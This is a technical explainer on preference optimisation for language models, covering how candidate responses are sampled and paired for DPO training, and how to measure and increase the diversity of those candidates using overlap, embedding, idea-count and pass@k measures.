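# Sample diversity of candidate responses in preference optimisation of language models

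## How candidate responses are drawn, ranked and learned from

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Someone collects two or more responses to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training shifts the model's probabilities in favour of the winner relative to the loser. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict text, and usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. It is appealing because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The responses commonly come from sampling one model several times with different random seeds, so the value of the comparison depends on whether the samples differ in ways that matter.

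The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, the probability that the policy $\pi$ assigns to a response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the starting model, used to measure how much the policy has changed during training.

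Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The policy generates four responses, called the *candidate set*, and a judge scores them 2.1, 1.8, 1.7 and 0.1. The developer adds the best response (chosen) and the worst (rejected) to the training data as a *preference pair*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave the simplest version of this procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They sample two completions per prompt from the reference policy, have people label them, and minimise a single loss on the labelled pairs. This loss, called DPO, is now a standard choice.

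### Drawing the candidates

The simplest way to generate a response is what *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes as ancestral sampling. The software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, recomputes the distribution and repeats until it draws an end marker. The seed initialises the random number generator used for these draws and is not used to compute the probabilities, so a new seed gives another sample from the same distribution over responses. If some kind of response has probability $p$, then $k$ independent samples contain at least one instance with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so using more seeds raises the chance of finding a rare response without changing $p$. For a response the policy gives once in a thousand tries, the chance is 0.8% with eight samples and about 6% with 64.

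*Seed variation* means the differences that come from this random draw alone, with model, prompt and settings fixed. Real servers also add a little noise. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 completions of one prompt included 80 different versions even with all deliberate randomness switched off. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server adds numbers in a different order as its load changes, which changes the rounding. Google Cloud accordingly promises only a best effort at repeating a response under a fixed seed (*Content generation parameters*).

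Temperature, unlike the seed, does change the distribution. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}.$$

A temperature of $T$ raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power $1/T$. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off before the word "light". At $T=1$, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, a ratio of about 76 to 1. At $T=3$, the probabilities are 34.4% and 8.1%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The order of the tokens stays the same. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. This is why vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, raises an error if a user asks for several outputs at temperature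 zero.

High temperatures also raise the probability of the many poor tokens in the tail of the distribution. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced incoherent GPT-2 text to tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together carry too much probability. They proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from that set. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two.

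Min-p, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, instead sets a probability floor at a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a setting of 0.1 puts the floor at 0.08 when the top token has a probability of 0.8, and at 0.005 when it has a probability of 0.05, which lets many more tokens through. In the rainbow sentence at $T=3$, top-p still admits "water" and "moisture", whereas min-p leaves only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%). Min-p doesn't account for how the remaining probability is spread, which can differ widely between two distributions with the same top probability, as *Top-H Decoding* (2025) points out.

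Researchers dispute whether min-p gives a better trade-off between quality and variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues measured 18.4% accuracy for min-p against 0.7% for top-p at temperature 1.5, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. But both samplers did best at 0.7, the lowest temperature in that comparison, where top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings and found that min-p's advantage held in 1 of 12 comparisons after correction for multiple testing. They also ran nine models on GSM8K and found little difference between the samplers when each was tried with the same number of settings. Min-p seems useful for someone who has already decided to sample at a high temperature, but a weak reason to choose one.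 Both teams evaluated the sampled text itself and did not train a model on it.

Top-p and min-p sampling give every token below their cutoff a probability of zero, so preference data built with them cannot include a response that needs an excluded token at that point, however many samples are drawn. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied no cutoff when drawing training candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. For testing, they lowered temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, and diversity measured under one pair of settings does not carry over to the other.

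### Ranking them and forming a pair

The judge may be a person, another language model working from a written rubric, or a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a numerical score as a stand-in for human judgement. For maths, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for open-ended requests and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For maths, they checked the answers against known ones and paired a correct response with an incorrect one, both picked at random. If the samples for a problem were all right or all wrong, they could not form a pair and skipped the problem for that training step. This excluded roughly half of the maths samples in each batch.

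The usual model of how scores turn into preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where the reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ is to prompt $x$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap in reward counts. If the scores for the blue-sky responses are on this scale, a judge prefers the best to the worst 88% of the time but prefers the best to the runner-up only 57% of the time, so a single label on the closer pair is not far from a coin toss. The model also assumes that preferences never run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

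### From preferences to a loss

Training should raise the reward without letting the policy drift far from where it started. Written out, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses from the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

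This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential in the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero, but a rare one can become much more likely. For example, if the reference policy gives a response once in a thousand tries and that response scores one point above all others, then at $\beta=0.1$ its weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the rest, and the optimal policy produces it 96% of the time. Eight samples from the reference policy would miss it more than 99% of the time. The formula describes what training would reach if the reward of every possible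 response were known, but a candidate set supplies the rewards of only a few.

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

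$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. No separate reward model appears in it. Each training step pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ up and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ down, with most force on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. If the two responses are the same string, the pushes cancel exactly.

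The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. Suppose the chosen response becomes 2.7 times likelier than under the reference policy (a log-ratio of +1) and the rejected one falls by the same factor (−1). The difference is 2. If the chosen response instead drops to 5% of its original probability (−3) and the rejected one to 0.7% (−5), the difference is still 2 and the loss is the same. When the chosen response's probability falls while the loss improves, researchers call it *likelihood displacement*.

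### Offline and online, on-policy and off-policy

Preference data is *offline* if collection stops before training starts and *online* if it continues during training. Separately, the data is *on-policy* if the responses come from the current policy and *off-policy* if they come from somewhere else, such as another model, a human writer or an old version of the policy. All four combinations occur. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the two distinctions separate in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, but much of the literature does not. *Humanline* (2025), for example, follows common usage in writing "online" for data that is both online and on-policy, and "offline" for data that is both offline and off-policy.

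| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Sample pairs once from the starting model, then train that same model on them | Run DPO on a public preference dataset that other models wrote |
| **Online** | Draw new candidates from the latest weights at every training step | Keep drawing new candidates, but from a copy that is up to 100 updates old |

Offline on-policy data is strictly on-policy only until the first update, because training changes the policy but not the data. For public datasets, where the model that generated the responses may be unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses to bring the reference policy closer to the data.

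Lanchantin and colleagues treated online training as a matter of degree, set by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates candidates. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, and they also tried 5, 10 and 100. The point on this scale where training stops being on-policy is a convention. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DPO often replaces, is called on-policy although it makes several updates on each batch of samples. Even training at $s=1$ can fail to be strictly on-policy, because the sampling and training software may produce slightly different numbers. Thinking Machines found that these small differences were enough to make the reward collapse partway through a reinforcement-learning run unless the training corrected for them.

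The distinction also matters for the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own current responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that measuring this penalty therefore requires fresh samples. Offline DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the responses in its dataset, so its loss does not directly control the probabilities of other responses.

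### Three things called diversity

Papers on preference data use the word "diversity" for at least three properties. *Variation within a candidate set* is how much the responses to a single prompt differ, for example whether the four blue-sky explanations differ in accuracy, approach or tone, or only in wording. This variation limits which comparisons a judge can make. *Coverage* is a property of the whole dataset. It is how much probability the sampling distribution gives to the responses that the trained policy should end up producing. Song and colleagues use it to explain why offline methods can fall behind online ones. *Variety in the trained model's outputs* is how much the model's answers differ when a user asks the same question several times.

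Increasing one kind of diversity does not always increase the others. A dataset can have a hundred thousand prompts on every subject but offer almost nothing to compare within each candidate set if the eight responses to each prompt are near-paraphrases. Candidates sampled at a high temperature can differ a great deal and still leave out the response that the policy ought to learn, if most of the differences are mistakes. Training on varied candidates can also produce a model with little variety in its responses if the judge always favours the same style. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer, but its strength depends on $\beta$. In the worked example above, at $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gave one response 96% of the time despite the penalty.

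## Measuring how much samples from one model differ

A developer who has sampled eight responses to a prompt needs to know whether they differ enough for a judge to compare them usefully. Two responses can contradict each other while sharing almost every word, or make the same point without sharing a phrase, so the common measures of difference often disagree. The right measure depends on what the training is meant to change.

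Suppose the model answers the blue-sky prompt eight times. Six responses explain that air scatters blue light more than red, one suggests shining a torch through a glass of milky water to see the effect, and one wrongly claims that the sky reflects the sea.

### Wording, meaning and ideas

The oldest measures count shared wording. BLEU, which began in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts have in common. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used a version that also works for languages without spaces between words. It takes the set $G_i$ of all four-character sequences in response $i$ and computes

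$$J(i,j)=\frac{|G_i\cap G_j|}{|G_i\cup G_j|},$$

which is 1 if two responses contain exactly the same sequences and 0 if they share none. Overlap scores treat a paraphrase as a new answer. They also barely register a change that reverses the meaning, such as swapping "blue" and "red" in "blue light scatters more than red". And they reach their limit early. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative writing, scores based on word sequences were already close to their maximum for sets that a language-model judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity.

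Embedding similarity aims at meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a set of $n$ responses with vectors $\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_n$, the usual summary is the average over all pairs:

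$$\bar{c}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j).$$

Embedding similarity may not match human judgement well. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. The rank correlation with the meaning ratings was 0.417 for embeddings of whole responses, 0.538 for BLEU and 0.606 for a method that embeds each sentence and matches sentences across the two responses. Ninety pairs are too few to rank the three methods firmly, but the results do not support the assumption that whole-response embeddings capture meaning better than word overlap does. Whole-response embeddings had no significant correlation with the form ratings, while a simple comparison of whether the responses used lists had a correlation of 0.590.

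The measured difference also depends on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models with an embedding of meaning, but 0.348 and 0.089 with an embedding of style. The distances in meaning therefore don't show how much variety is available for training a model's tone.

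A third approach sorts the responses into groups that express the same idea and counts the groups. The blue-sky set has three. A raw count gives an idea that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared six times, so researchers often report the *effective number of ideas*, the exponential of the entropy of the group shares:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of responses in group $i$. If all groups are the same size, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals the number of groups. For shares of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is $0.75\times0.288+2\times0.125\times2.079\approx0.736$, and its exponential is about 2.1. The set is about as varied as one with two equally common ideas.

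For preference data, the pairs matter more than the responses. Eight responses make $8\times7/2=28$ possible pairs. The six scattering explanations make $6\times5/2=15$ of them, so 54% of the possible comparisons are between two responses that give the same explanation. A judge can still prefer one of the two for its clarity or length, but those 15 labels don't help teach the model which explanation to give.

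The average similarity does not show this structure. If same-idea pairs in the blue-sky set have a similarity of 0.9 and different-idea pairs 0.7, the average is $(15\times0.9+13\times0.7)/28\approx0.81$. Eight rewordings of a single idea would give the same average if every pair had a similarity of 0.81.

A weakness of grouping is that someone must decide when two responses count as the same. A coarse rule merges the milk-and-torch response with the scattering explanations, because both rely on scattering, while a fine rule splits the six by the analogy they use. If embeddings are used to automate the grouping, someone must still choose a similarity threshold. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) linked any two ideas whose similarity was above a threshold and found 47.8% unique concepts in a pool from GPT-4o with default prompting, compared with 98.8%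 in a human pool. It notes that these values depend on the threshold and the embedding model. The count and the effective number also tend to grow with the number of samples, so they are comparable only between sets of the same size.

The *spread of reward*, meaning the range or standard deviation of the judge's scores within a set, is the measure closest to what pair selection uses. But it is near zero both for eight copies of one answer and for eight different answers of equal quality. A wide spread may also come from the reward model's errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the average ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The correlation fell when they kept only responses that people had rated about equally good. Some of that fall is inevitable because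 correlations shrink when ratings cover a narrower range. But if people consider all eight responses equally good, the highest and lowest scores mostly reflect the reward model's biases.

These measures correlate more strongly when used to compare methods than individual sets of responses. In *One Model, Many Modes*, the scores from a judge, embeddings and word sequences correlated at 0.55 to 0.67 across 60 experimental conditions, and less strongly across single sets of ten responses. Any of them can help compare two temperatures over a thousand prompts, but none is reliable enough to use alone when deciding whether a single candidate set is worth labelling.

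### How repetitive are open-ended samples?

Jiang and colleagues measured repetition on 100 queries that users had sent to a chatbot, each of which allows many good answers. They drew 50 responses per query from each of 25 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and averaged the embedding similarity within each pool of responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the pools.

They then tried min-p sampling with a setting of 0.1 at temperature 2.0. Fewer response pairs had a similarity above 0.9, but they found that 81% still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 71% to 82%, and two Qwen models returned the same motto for a self-help page word for word.

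Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated queries, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. They proposed a stricter baseline of paired responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

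They measured how similar responses with different ideas are, using the original responses of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. For 50 prompts, they clustered the response embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 responses per prompt and assign each to a core idea. The median similarity of pairs with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. At the 0.8 threshold, 32% and 20% of these pairs, respectively, counted as convergent.

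Even after this correction, responses to one prompt are more alike than a shared topic alone would make them. The 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported is 1.9 times the first figure and 3.1 times the second. The baseline may even be too strict, because it comes from model responses and so includes any house style that makes different ideas read alike. Similarity is also a poor way to identify a shared idea, which is the more useful result for assessing a candidate set. Given one same-idea pair and one different-idea pair, the same-idea pair has the higher similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

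Jiang and colleagues have since qualified their baseline in the current version of *Artificial Hivemind*, describing the figure for unrelated queries as a reference for the similarity scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

Davey and colleagues provide part of the human comparison that both papers lack. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and drew 50 responses per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. Average similarity was 0.857 between two samples from one model, 0.750 between responses from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. The model responses were about four times as long as the human ones, but the gap between same-model and human similarity hardly changed when they cut every text to 500 characters, and it also appeared in four-character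 overlap. Because a person can't be resampled, the study compares repeated samples from one model with answers from different people, which is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether to sample the same model again or use a different author.

The problem seems to persist in more recent models. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families through releases from 2024 to 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 nearly always named one of a small group of cities when asked for a random city anywhere in the world.

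### One common answer and a long tail

Repetitive responses can be split among a few competing ideas, or most can share one idea while the rest offer many rare alternatives. The second pattern gives a developer a wider range of ideas to work with. In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. Their responses appeared as two clusters in a two-dimensional plot, one around rivers and one around weavers.

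Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 mostly newer models, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 record everything that each response compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% sculptors, 16.4% pickpockets and 13.6% weavers, and other images were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses listed several metaphors. The effective number of images was 6.2 across all responses. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.9, slightly less than two equally common images would give. Most of the apparent variety therefore came from the lists, which 5 of the 15 models produced. A judge who compares two lists can't express a preference between the metaphors in them, so a developer who counts ideas should count one per response.

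Responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested. The most common idea accounted for 68% of responses about time but only 23% of responses about nature. A diversity figure from a few prompts can therefore be too high or too low.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt would produce more of the less common responses. They tried five rewordings, including a request to avoid clichés and an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised embedding-based diversity on average. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which is within the range of chance, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. It remains unclear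 whether rewording the prompt adds usable ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the responses.

### Counting answers that a user would value

Variety is of little use if the answers are bad, so the benchmark *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both variety and quality. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 of its prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took another 1,000 from real conversations. They count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as new.

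To apply this definition at scale, they labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The software compares each new response with one random member of every existing group, then adds it to the first group that matches or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups among $k$ samples is the score $\mathrm{distinct}_k$. The classifier's accuracy on the 100 held-out pairs is given as 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix. Because the classifier errs this often, the counts are better for comparing models than for judging the diversity of responses to a single prompt.

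A second score adds quality. It imagines a user who, after each response, asks for another with probability 0.8, and it credits a response only if it starts a new group:

$$\mathrm{utility}_k=\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.8^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{response } i \text{ is new}]\;u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is a quality score from 1 to 10, based on a reward model, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ten different responses worth 8 each score 8. Ten versions of one response worth 8 score only 1.8.

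Zhang and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt from 20 models at temperature 1. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers on average and Claude 3 Opus 2.0. Within a model family, the larger versions often gave fewer:

| Model | Parameters | Distinct answers in 10 samples | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
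| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The pattern has exceptions. The 405-billion-parameter Llama gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion one. The Llama models also come from three releases that differ in training as well as size. The 1-billion model had the most distinct answers in the table but the lowest utility, which shows why diversity scores need a quality check. Davey and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the smallest Gemma 3 models scored as highly diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were producing incoherent text.

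Eight of the benchmark's authors answered the 100 hand-written prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most models. A system prompt asking for unique answers did little to narrow the gap. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that rewording changes embedding scores more than it changes the count of ideas. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked better, and made the answers of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tried about as varied as the human group's. But those responses are not independent samples from one prompt, because each depends on the ones before it.

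### Mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, nearly identical samples can differ in correctness. Two solutions may match line by line until one drops a minus sign. The pair would appear redundant by both embedding similarity and word overlap, yet it provides a clear comparison between a right and a wrong answer. Since correctness is what matters here, the natural measure is the share of correct answers in the candidate set.

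If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, $c(n-c)$ of the pairs set a right answer against a wrong one. With two correct answers among eight, that is 12 pairs of the 28. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ samples include at least one of each kind is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight independent samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 99% at $p=0.5$, 57% at $p=0.9$ and 8% at $p=0.99$. Problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore rarely produce a usable pair.

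Published results usually give a related number, pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. The standard estimate, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, draws $n\ge k$ samples, counts the correct ones and computes

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With two correct among eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. As *LUMOS* (2026) points out, the measure doesn't account for variety among the correct solutions. It also doesn't show how often all $k$ samples were correct, which a developer needs to know before forming pairs.

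*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports three runs of GPT-5.3-Codex on a task that requires turning programming problems into formal specifications, which are then checked with test cases. The model solved between 56% and 58% of problems in each run. It succeeded at least once on 75.6% of problems and all three times on 34.8%. By subtraction, the three samples included both a success and a failure on about 41% of problems. If every problem had been equally hard, the same success rate would have given a mixed result on about 74%. The actual share is lower because the model reliably solves some problems and reliably fails others, and repeated sampling on those problems doesn't produce both successes and failures.

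As a model masters a type of task, its samples for a given task are less often a mixture of right and wrong. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) found that GLM 4.7 Flash wrote working quantum-computing code on 25% of single attempts and solved 40% of tasks at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85% and 88%. If both Claude figures come from the same three samples per task, between 5% and 9% of tasks produced both working and failing code.

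Correct code samples can also repeat one another. On one programming problem, *Sampling More, Getting Less* found that most of the probability fell on a small subset of the valid solutions. In *StoryCoder* (2026), rewriting coding problems as narratives outperformed plain repeated sampling with more than about four samples. The advantage kept growing with more samples on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that changing the prompt can produce solutions that new seeds seldom produce.

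### A check before labelling

Labels cost more than samples, so it pays to inspect a small pool first. The following check takes about 100 prompts.

1. Choose prompts from every kind in the dataset and draw candidates with the model, temperature, cutoffs and number of samples planned for the full run.
2. Remove responses that are incoherent, cut off or off the topic, and note how many there were. Otherwise they will count as diversity.
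3. Group the remaining responses to each prompt by the difference that training should teach: right or wrong for mathematics, the recommendation for advice, the tone for customer service. Have two people group some of the sets independently, because a finer or coarser rule changes every later number.
4. For each prompt, record the share of the largest group, the effective number of groups and the share of pairs that fall within one group. Look at the whole range as well as the average, and keep open-ended and checkable prompts apart.
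5. Have the judge compare some pairs twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If the verdict often changes, the difference in reward is too small to learn from.
6. Before automating the grouping with embeddings, compare the similarity scores of same-group and different-group pairs from step 3. If the two ranges overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them.

In the blue-sky set, the within-group share was 54%. At that rate, if a developer labelled one random pair for each of 10,000 prompts, about 5,400 of those pairs would contain the same idea twice.

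For some prompts, all eight samples will fall into a single group. This doesn't prove that the model can't produce other ideas, since an idea that appears in 5% of responses will be missing from eight samples about two times in three. It will be missing from fifty samples only 8% of the time. Drawing 50 responses for a handful of these prompts therefore shows whether more seeds would help or whether the candidates have to come from another source.

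## Choosing where the candidates come from

If fifty samples for a prompt all express the same idea, drawing more from the same distribution is an inefficient way to find a different one. A developer can instead raise the temperature, ask for several different answers at once, show the model its earlier answers, or sample from another model. The table compares these options with ordinary sampling from one model.

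| Source of candidates | Variety gained | Quality lost | Cost of a candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Mostly in wording, with no steady effect on the values expressed | Grows with temperature | Same as ordinary sampling |
| Several answers in one pass | Large | Little for most models tested | One call with a long output |
| Each answer written in view of the earlier ones | Large | Little for most models tested, severe for one | One call per answer, in sequence |
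| Verbalised sampling (answers with stated probabilities) | Large, but perhaps no larger than from a plain list | Small, and smaller for stronger models | One call for about five answers |
| Several models | Moderate | Depends on the weakest model, and the policy may learn to recognise the source | Access to every model |
| An earlier checkpoint or a base model | Large for poems | Base models often don't follow instructions | One more model to run |

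### What people prefer and what models offer

The fullest evidence concerns values. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice), and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

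Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses by hand, usually one for each end of a value scale and one in the middle. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Preferences varied widely within every country and much less between countries.

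The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o place each response on the two scales. In English, nearly every model's average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the participants' scores lay in the region the models covered.

That figure leaves out the times participants picked the default answer (61% in the United States and 35% in India), so it doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what models normally write. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues included those choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

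For preference data, it is more useful to measure how often a set of four responses contains at least one that expresses a given value. With independent sampling at temperature 1, an average of 15% of sets across the models contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, but two responses can differ in most of their words and still give the same secular advice.

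Changing the language had a clearer effect. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Sampling in one language and translating into another might therefore make a candidate set more diverse, though Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest this without testing it.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Independent samples cannot avoid repeating one another, because the model generates each without access to the rest. In *negatively correlated sampling*, including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to be included. A standard version, the determinantal point process, chooses a set with probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two equally good responses with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for unrelated ones.

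Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, telling the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and having it write all four in one output. The instruction names no particular value, yet coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

In one of their examples, the user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent responses all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one response treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, and another suggested starting with five minutes of work. An annotator can express a view about work and rest only by choosing among the responses in the second set.

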